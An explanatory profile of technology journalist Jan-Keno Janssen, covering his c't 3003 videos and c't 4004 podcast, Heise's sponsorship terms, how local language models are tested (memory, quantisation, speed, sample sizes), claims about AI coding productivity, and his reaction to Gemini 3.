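# Jan-Keno Janssen on AI hype and the marketing claims of AI companies

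## Who is Jan-Keno Janssen, and where does he publish his judgements on AI?

Jan-Keno Janssen is a German technology journalist at c't, a computer magazine from Hanover. He hosts the magazine's YouTube channel, c't 3003, and since late 2025 has co-hosted a weekly podcast, c't 4004, with his friend Christian Lutz-Weicken. He covers AI alongside smartphones, tiny computers and electric scooters. AI companies make large promises about productivity and about machines that will soon match human thinking. Janssen assesses these promises as a consumer technology reviewer, by trying the products.

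c't first appeared in late 1983 and now comes out every two weeks. Its publisher, Heise Medien, belongs to a family-owned group that also runs directories and price-comparison sites. In c't's *Mediadaten 2026* (2025), the price list for advertisers, Heise puts the magazine's sales at 245,160 copies an issue, 142,881 of them to subscribers, and its readership at 924,000. Independent product tests come first in the list of what the magazine offers these readers.

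Before AI, Janssen covered virtual reality, among other subjects. He signed the editorial of a magazine issue on the topic, probably from around 2016, when the Vive and Oculus headsets he mentions went on sale. The issue came with a cardboard viewer for readers' own phones. He admitted that the viewer could not match the headsets' picture quality but promised readers a feel for the technology's "revolutionary potential", and he ended by suggesting that they might all meet in the metaverse. Headsets have remained a niche product. The editorial is not a fair test of his forecasting, because it also had to sell the issue. Still, Janssen came to AI as someone who enjoys new technology and had already seen high expectations for another technology up close.

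### The channel

Heise's advertising material gives no founding date for c't 3003, but the channel was well established by the time c't (2023) ran a spoof interview for its own fortieth birthday, set in 2062 in Janssen's "digital loft" in orbit around the Earth. When the interviewer asks for a closing rap, Janssen declines and asks whether anybody has some AI to hand. This humour is typical of the channel, which Heise advertises as sometimes silly but always technically sound, and as proof that entertainment and serious technology journalism can go together.

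The channel publishes a new video every week, usually on a Friday, lasting ten to twenty minutes. In a sponsorship sheet, c't (2024) counted 149,000 subscribers in July 2024 and named two presenters, Janssen and Johannes Börnsen. The price list for 2026 gives a figure of 220,000 and mentions only "the experienced video makers around Jan-Keno Janssen". Heise promises sponsors at least 50,000 views in the first four weeks and says that some topics bring well over 200,000. The 2024 sheet describes the target group as 93 per cent male, with 63 per cent aged 16 to 44. Those shares come from a German readership survey and seem to describe c't readers who watch online video, so they are only a rough guide to the channel's audience.

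More than 60 c't editors support the presenters with their specialist knowledge. This makes the videos more reliable, but harder to attribute to one person. In heise online's *Wir haben ein 3003-Video mit ArtCraft geschnitten!* ("We edited a 3003 video with ArtCraft!"), the team tried out editing software on one of its own episodes, and the description refers viewers to a written test by a colleague named André. A verdict in such a video may be Janssen's, André's or the team's, so only what Janssen says or signs himself counts as his view.

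The channel also has a newsletter, which the team advertises under videos unrelated to AI, such as heise online's *Open-Source Smartwatch (für Nerds)*. The advertising agency iq digital lists it as "c't 3003 Hype" among Heise's best-known newsletters in *High-quality, independent IT & tech journalism*. It is almost certainly the one in the 2026 price list with 6,000 subscribers and the motto "Was bleibt vom Hype?" ("What remains of the hype?"). It goes out every second Thursday and assesses current trends and where they may lead.

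### The podcast

c't 4004 is younger and looser. According to the show's own description, which appears in Rephonic's *c't 4004*, an entry in a podcast directory, Janssen and Lutz-Weicken talk about technology every Thursday and give away trade secrets from the world of technology journalists. At worst, the description goes on, the result is a review of the week, and at best it is magic. The notes to the second episode mention Gemini 3, a language model that Google released in November 2025, and a later episode is the last of that year, which places the start in the final weeks of 2025.

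Heise tells advertisers that c't's *The Best Buddies podcast* offers 40 to 70 minutes of "entertaining, opinionated" talk with regular segments, also available as video on the c't 3003 channel. Episodes sometimes run longer. The twenty-second, released in early May 2026, lasted an hour and 56 minutes. That week, the show ranked third in Apple Podcasts' *Technologie* chart for Germany. It had released 22 episodes in roughly half a year, close to the weekly schedule Heise advertises.

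One regular segment is the "Take der Woche" (opinion of the week). Early takes were that trailers are diabolical, that the classified-ads site Kleinanzeigen is dead for anything that needs shipping, and that podcasts are the last medium free of the chase for clicks. Another, the closest to the subject of AI, was that the "dead internet theory" is sadly true, meaning that bots and machine-made content now account for most of what happens online. The show notes do not identify which of the two hosts gave each opinion. Remarks can safely be attributed to Janssen where the notes name him, as they do for the remark that Gemini 3 impressed and frightened him.

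### A tested video and a remark in conversation

Janssen's views on AI therefore reach the public in two different forms, which do not deserve equal weight. For a video, the team picks a question, tries the product and decides what to show. *s3ntube · Lokale KI* (Spaan, 2026) reproduces the chapter list of a c't 3003 video from November 2026 about running AI on one's own computer. More than seven minutes of the video cover test machines and measured values, and other chapters cover memory, installation and the differences between operating systems. A viewer who doubts the result can go back to the measurements or try the same thing at home.

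On the podcast, two friends react to the week's news, partly to amuse each other, and the format rewards strong opinions over careful ones. If Janssen calls a new model frightening there, the remark is good evidence of his reaction that week but weak evidence of what the model can do. The show notes are even weaker evidence because they reduce a long exchange to half a line or leave it out. For example, the entire description of the twenty-second episode is "Keno is back in Germany."

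Janssen's video tests show whether a product works, but the podcast is a better place to find out what he expects from AI and whether he is excited or worried about it. In conversation he speaks for himself, while a video blends the work of several people. A YouTube title also has to attract clicks, so it may be bolder than the test behind it. Because the podcast comes out every week, a change of mind should show up there sooner than in the videos, which cover a given topic once or twice a year.

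### Who pays for the work

Readers pay for the magazine, and advertisers pay for space in it and alongside everything else published under its name. Heise sells sponsorship of each c't 3003 episode to a single advertiser. In 2024, the smallest package cost €5,500 for up to 30 seconds at the start of a video. Heise recommended it for software and digital services, which include most AI products. For €7,900, the team would also show the product, for about a minute. The largest package, at €13,500, was a product placement that lasted at least four weeks. The 2026 price list has only the two smaller packages, at €6,200 and €8,200.

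If Heise sold 52 episodes a year at the 2026 list prices, sponsorship would bring in between €322,000 and €426,000, less than 0.2 per cent of the Heise group's 2024 revenue of €248 million. No single sponsor can therefore put much pressure on the publisher, though the money may matter a good deal more to the channel.

Heise charges podcast advertisers €125 per thousand contacts for a spot before or during an episode, with a minimum order of €1,500. The 2026 price list applies this rate to eight c't podcasts, which together have more than 240,000 downloads a month. c't 4004, which was a few weeks old when the list came out, is not among the eight, and Heise invites advertisers to ask for an offer.

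The 2024 sheet grants sponsors an "approval loop", in which they brief the team ten working days before the broadcast and can sign off the sponsored segment in advance. As worded, this right covers only that segment. Neither the sheet nor the 2026 price list contains a rule that keeps sponsors out of editorial decisions or stops a company from sponsoring an episode about its own field. c't praises its own "journalistic independence" and offers advertisers a trustworthy editorial setting. Because Heise is selling its reputation for independence, it has a commercial reason to protect it. That reason is fairly strong for a magazine that depends on product tests, but readers cannot hold Heise to it as they could to a written rule. The descriptions under the team's videos link to a separate video on how the channel finances itself.

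### Language models, agents and AGI

Most of the AI products that Janssen discusses are built on a language model, a program that produces text and consists mainly of a very large set of numbers. During training, the program predicts the next word in one passage after another, and a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is poor. After enough text, the program can continue almost any passage sensibly. Companies then train it further on examples of helpful answers, and the result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The program usually picks each word with an element of chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and a single try is weak evidence of how well the chatbot works.

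Some companies publish a model's finished numbers, called weights, so that anyone with a strong enough computer can download and run it. These open-weight models suit a reviewer well because the maker cannot quietly change the model between two tests, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers, and viewers can repeat the test on their own machines.

An agent is a language model with tools. The user sets a goal, and the model proposes a first step, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never detects its mistakes will complete a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Good agents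 detect many of their mistakes and try again, so judging an agent requires watching the whole task, not just an impressive first step.

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and even with this one, people can disagree about which work counts, which people to compare against, and how close the match must be. Experts also disagree about how to reach AGI. Science Media Center held a press briefing for German journalists on whether language models could lead there, titled *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), or "Are language models a path to general artificial intelligence?". If a company announces AGI within three years, its claim can't be tested until it explains what would count as AGI.

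### A claim and a demonstration

AI hype, in the sense relevant to Janssen's work, means claims about AI that go beyond what anyone has shown to work. Such a claim need not be false. If a company promises something in spring that its product cannot do, and delivers it by autumn, the promise was still hype when the company made it. A reviewer who said so was right, even if they later have to revise the verdict.

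A marketing video often doesn't prove the ability it appears to show. If a program manages a task in three tries out of ten and the company records ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent, and the audience will see that one. The recording is genuine, but the program will fail most of the time for a customer who buys it. To show an ability, a tester, preferably one who doesn't work for the seller, has to choose the task beforehand, use the version that customers can get, and report the failures along with the successes.

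Promised productivity gains are harder to check than a program's abilities. A reviewer can find out in an afternoon whether a program writes a usable summary of a meeting. It is harder to tell whether an office gets more done with it, because people also spend time checking and correcting the summary, and reading summaries that nobody would otherwise have written. Measuring the gain would require comparing similar workers with and without the program over weeks or months, which a channel that publishes a new video every Friday can rarely do.

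## How does he test what AI companies say their products can do?

In the November 2026 video *Lokale KI: Das läuft auf DEINEM Rechner* ("Local AI: this runs on YOUR computer"), Janssen's channel c't 3003 tested how much AI a viewer's own computer can run. Local AI means running a language model at home instead of sending questions to a company's servers. The description of heise online's video uses "we" when making recommendations, so they are the team's and not necessarily Janssen's own.

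*Lokale KI* (2026), a guide on the website of HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, sums up the promise of local AI. The user installs a free program called Ollama, downloads an open model once, and can then ask questions offline without a login or subscription. Setup takes a few minutes, and the user's data never leaves the machine. Anyone can check that the model works offline by unplugging the network cable and asking another question. It is harder to find out whether the answers are good and how expensive the computer has to be.

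The team took up both questions. According to Spaan's published chapter list, the video opens with almost three minutes on the current state of local models, followed by two minutes on a "giraffe test". The list gives only the test's name. If every model gets the same odd task, viewers can quickly compare the results without relying on the makers' published scores. The chapters on memory and test machines deal with the cost of the computer.

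### Fitting a model into memory

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if the model's weights fit in memory. Makers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights, also called parameters, needs 16 GB. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs 4 GB.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round. It divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the 16 permitted values might be −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7, and a weight of 0.234 would become 0.2. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the model in the example to 4.5 GB.

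The rounding makes the answers somewhat worse. The difference is usually hard to notice at 8 bits, but quality tends to fall quickly below 4 bits. This affects how far buyers can rely on a company's claims, because companies usually report test scores for the unrounded model, while most people at home run a rounded one. A reviewer who tries the rounded version is testing what viewers will get.

The team's recommendations show how limited the memory can be. The recommended models all belong to Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In November, the team recommended Qwen 3.8-27b and Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, and suggested running the latter with a specialised program called Strata. An earlier c't 3003 video, heise online's *Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe* ("What I have learned about local AI"), advises people with 16 GB of fast graphics memory to use Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B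 in a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M. Spaan shared the video on 1 September 2026. Its advice is given as "I", but c't 3003 has had more than one presenter, so the speaker may not be Janssen.

The number before the "b" in a model's name gives its weights in billions, which is enough to work out the memory they need:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
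| Qwen 3.8-27b | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |

The September advice can work even though the model does not fit into 16 GB. Its calculated size is 17.5 GB, but Q4_K_M keeps some weights at higher precision, which brings it to about 21 GB. The model consists of many smaller networks and uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights (the "A3B" in its name) for each piece of text it produces. Part of it can therefore sit in the computer's slower main memory without making the model unbearably slow.

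### Why the team measured several devices

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer has to read every weight the model uses, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer. Qwen 3.8-27b has no "A" suffix, so it presumably uses all its weights every time, or 13.5 GB per token at 4 bits. A graphics card that reads 450 GB per second could then produce at most 33 tokens per second, and main memory that reads 90 GB per second fewer than 7. With a model that has 3 billion active weights, the computer reads only 1.5 GB per token, so the same main memory could produce up to 60 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, but the proportions are roughly right.

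Two computers with the same amount of memory can therefore differ fivefold in speed. Measurements on real devices help buyers see this difference, which neither the number of gigabytes on the box nor a label such as "AI-ready" reveals.

Agents need even more memory. While a model works, it stores intermediate results for all the text it has read so far. Llama 3 8B, a model Meta released in 2024, needs about 131 kilobytes for each token. A coding agent that reads a few long files soon reaches 32,000 tokens, and the intermediate results then take up 4.2 GB, slightly more than the model's own weights at 4 bits. A computer that can run a model for short chats may therefore run out of memory when the same model works as an agent. The team devoted a chapter to agents and the "harness", the software that carries out the steps a model proposes. The September advice also covered agents, with a suggestion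 to use the model with OpenCode, a free coding agent.

Another way to test a product is to compare it with a familiar one. Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Mein EIGENER Sprachassistent* ("My OWN voice assistant"), shared a Heise video about building a voice assistant that runs at home. One chapter compares it with Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant, and the last chapter covers its limits. The description includes a joke about a weekly "3003" watch party, but that is not enough evidence to count the video among Janssen's own tests.

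### What a few tries can prove

A short test is enough to check speed, memory use and installation. If a laptop produces 20 tokens per second today, it will produce about 20 tomorrow with the same model and settings, so a careful tester needs only a few runs. Most of the November video covers these topics.

A model's reliability is much harder to establish. A model that fails 45 per cent of the time will still solve five tasks in a row about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so five successes out of five cannot rule out a very high failure rate. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. Comparisons between models have the same problem. If two equally good models each solve a task half the time, testing each once will produce different results in half of all cases, and viewers will think one model is better.

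A small test can still refute a sweeping claim. If a company promises that its assistant can book any train journey and it fails on the first ordinary one, the promise is false, even though nobody yet knows how often the assistant fails. One genuine success also refutes a sceptic who calls a task impossible for AI. Buyers also learn things from a hands-on test that they wouldn't learn from a table of scores, such as that the installation is a nuisance or the fan is too loud for a living room.

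A larger test of local models would not cost much. The tester could write a short script that gives the model the same task a hundred times overnight and pay only for electricity, whereas cloud services charge for heavy use. Results for both local and cloud models go out of date quickly. Between the September and November videos, the recommendations changed from Qwen 3.6 to Qwen 3.8, and a verdict on the older model does not apply to the newer one.

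### Does AI make people more productive?

AI companies make some of their strongest productivity claims about coding. The news site Infobae (October 2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, reported that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This is good evidence of what Claude can do, because a company that depends on its software would be unlikely to accept so much code that did not work. But the figure does not show how much time the engineers saved.

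An engineer might work 40 hours a week and spend 12 of them writing code. Claude might then write 90 per cent of the code, cutting the engineer's own writing time to 2 hours. If checking Claude's work takes 5 extra hours, the same work takes 35 hours instead of 40, and output per hour rises by about 14 per cent. If checking takes 12 extra hours, the same work takes 42 hours, so the engineer loses time even though Claude still writes 90 per cent of the code.

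The share can also rise without replacing any human work. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day may still write 100 while Claude adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written. Some of those lines may be valuable, such as extra tests that catch errors, and others may only make the program longer and harder to maintain. Judging productivity requires knowing what the finished software is worth and how many hours went into it, including later repairs.

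Janssen's colleagues discussed whether people who code with AI are really more productive or "just busy in a different way" on another Heise podcast, c't uplink, according to the episode description in s3nnet's *s3ntube · Kann KI wirklich programmieren?* ("Can AI really program?"). The c't editor Peter Siering, who has programmed for decades, now uses AI every day and relied on it heavily for desinfec't, the magazine's Linux-based virus scanner. Denny Gille, an editor at heise+, took up programming only recently and has made much faster progress with AI than before. More than seven minutes of the episode are about persistence and tasks the AI failed at.

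These two colleagues' experiences don't show what Janssen himself thinks, but they do show why a single figure for time saved would be hard to interpret. Siering can compare his work with AI to decades of work without it, but Gille has no such baseline, and some of the programs a beginner makes with AI would otherwise not exist.

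## How have his views on AI progress and AGI changed since 2022?

Janssen's earliest dated verdict on AI in general comes from about December 2025. According to the podcast's show notes, Google's Gemini 3 had impressed and frightened him. There is no dated verdict from 2022 to compare this with, so any change in his views since then is undocumented.

The channel's product advice doesn't show whether Janssen's views on AI have changed. The c't 3003 team moved from Qwen 3.6 to Qwen 3.8 in autumn 2026 to keep up with new models. A reviewer can recommend a different model every two months without changing their opinion of AI as a whole.

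### Impressed and frightened by Gemini 3

Like Janssen, other users were impressed by Gemini 3. On its release in November 2025, it took first place on LMArena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The show notes on Rephonic highlight its ability to produce "depth-psychological" analyses from very limited material. Depth psychology, which began with Freud, explains behaviour by unconscious motives.

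Gemini can process a voice recording, for example, directly as sound. Software cuts the recording into short pieces and converts each into tokens, which the model processes together with the user's question. According to Google's documentation, each second of audio takes up 32 tokens, so an hour of speech takes up about 115,000, and Gemini 3 can take in about a million at once. The model can in principle use pauses, pitch and hesitation, which a transcript would lose.

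It is much harder to tell whether such an analysis is correct. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile, taken largely from an astrology book, and told them each profile was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. People readily recognise themselves in statements that fit almost anyone, and language models write such statements fluently. If the speaker is well known, a model may also draw on what it learned about them in training. Janssen has published hundreds of videos, so an accurate profile of him would prove little about what the model can infer from a voice.

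A fairer test would use recordings of strangers. Twenty people could each receive five profiles and try to identify the one based on their own voice. Guessing would produce about four correct choices. Nine or more would happen by luck only about once in a hundred tries, so that result would be good evidence that the model had detected something real about the speakers.

The notes give no reason for Janssen's fear, but two are plausible. If the analyses are accurate, anyone with a voice message can learn things about the sender that they never meant to reveal. If the analyses are wrong but convincing, an employer might still reject an applicant because of one. This second danger would remain even if a test showed that the model was bad at psychology.

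Google had moved on to Gemini 4 within a year, as the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). A model can be impressive when it comes out and outdated a year later, so this does not make Janssen's reaction wrong. Because he praised an analysis the model could already do, rather than predicting that AI would never manage one, later models could not refute him. His remark is therefore weak evidence of how well he judges where AI is going.

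The last episode of 2025 also covered "image generators that are creepy", though the show notes do not credit that description to either host. That phrase and the remark about Gemini 3 suggest that the podcast was by then focused at least as much on the consequences of AI that works as on whether it works. Two lines of show notes are too little to tell whether Janssen's own worries had shifted.

### The dead internet theory

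In the Gemini episode, one of the two hosts also called the dead internet theory "sadly really true". The speaker may have been Lutz-Weicken, so the opinion cannot be attributed to Janssen.

The theory spread from an anonymous forum post in 2021. Its full version also holds that governments and companies filled the internet with bots to manipulate the public. Nothing in the notes suggests that either host believes in this conspiracy.

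Whether machines dominate the internet depends on what one counts. The security company Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* put automated programs at 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024. That supports the theory for traffic, but much of this traffic comes from programs that fetch pages and write nothing. The figure doesn't measure how much of the internet's text is machine-written, or how much of what people read is, and those two shares can differ widely. If a website publishes 1,000 machine-written articles with 10 readers each and 10 human-written ones with 10,000 readers each, machines wrote 99 per cent of the articles but only about 9 per cent of what people read. The take is therefore easier to defend as a description of what fills the internet than of what people see there.

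### AGI and the heads of AI companies

In the show notes and video descriptions, Janssen gives no date or probability for AGI and does not comment on superintelligence or an AI bubble. The nearest thing to a comment on a company leader is a question in the third episode: "Everything OK, Alex Karp of Palantir?" Karp heads Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. The question probably refers to his restless manner during an interview at the New York Times's DealBook Summit that December, which had drawn a lot of attention online. Whichever host asked it, the question is about Karp's behaviour, not his promises or predictions about AI.

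Janssen's fear of Gemini 3 also doesn't mean he expects AGI soon. Someone could think AGI is decades away and still worry about what today's models can infer about a person.

Comparing Janssen with researchers also requires separating when AGI might arrive from how it might be reached. In August 2025, Science Media Center invited three AI experts to a briefing on whether language models lead to AGI at all. Someone can admire Gemini 3 and hold either view, since a model can be extremely useful even if its line of research never leads to AGI.
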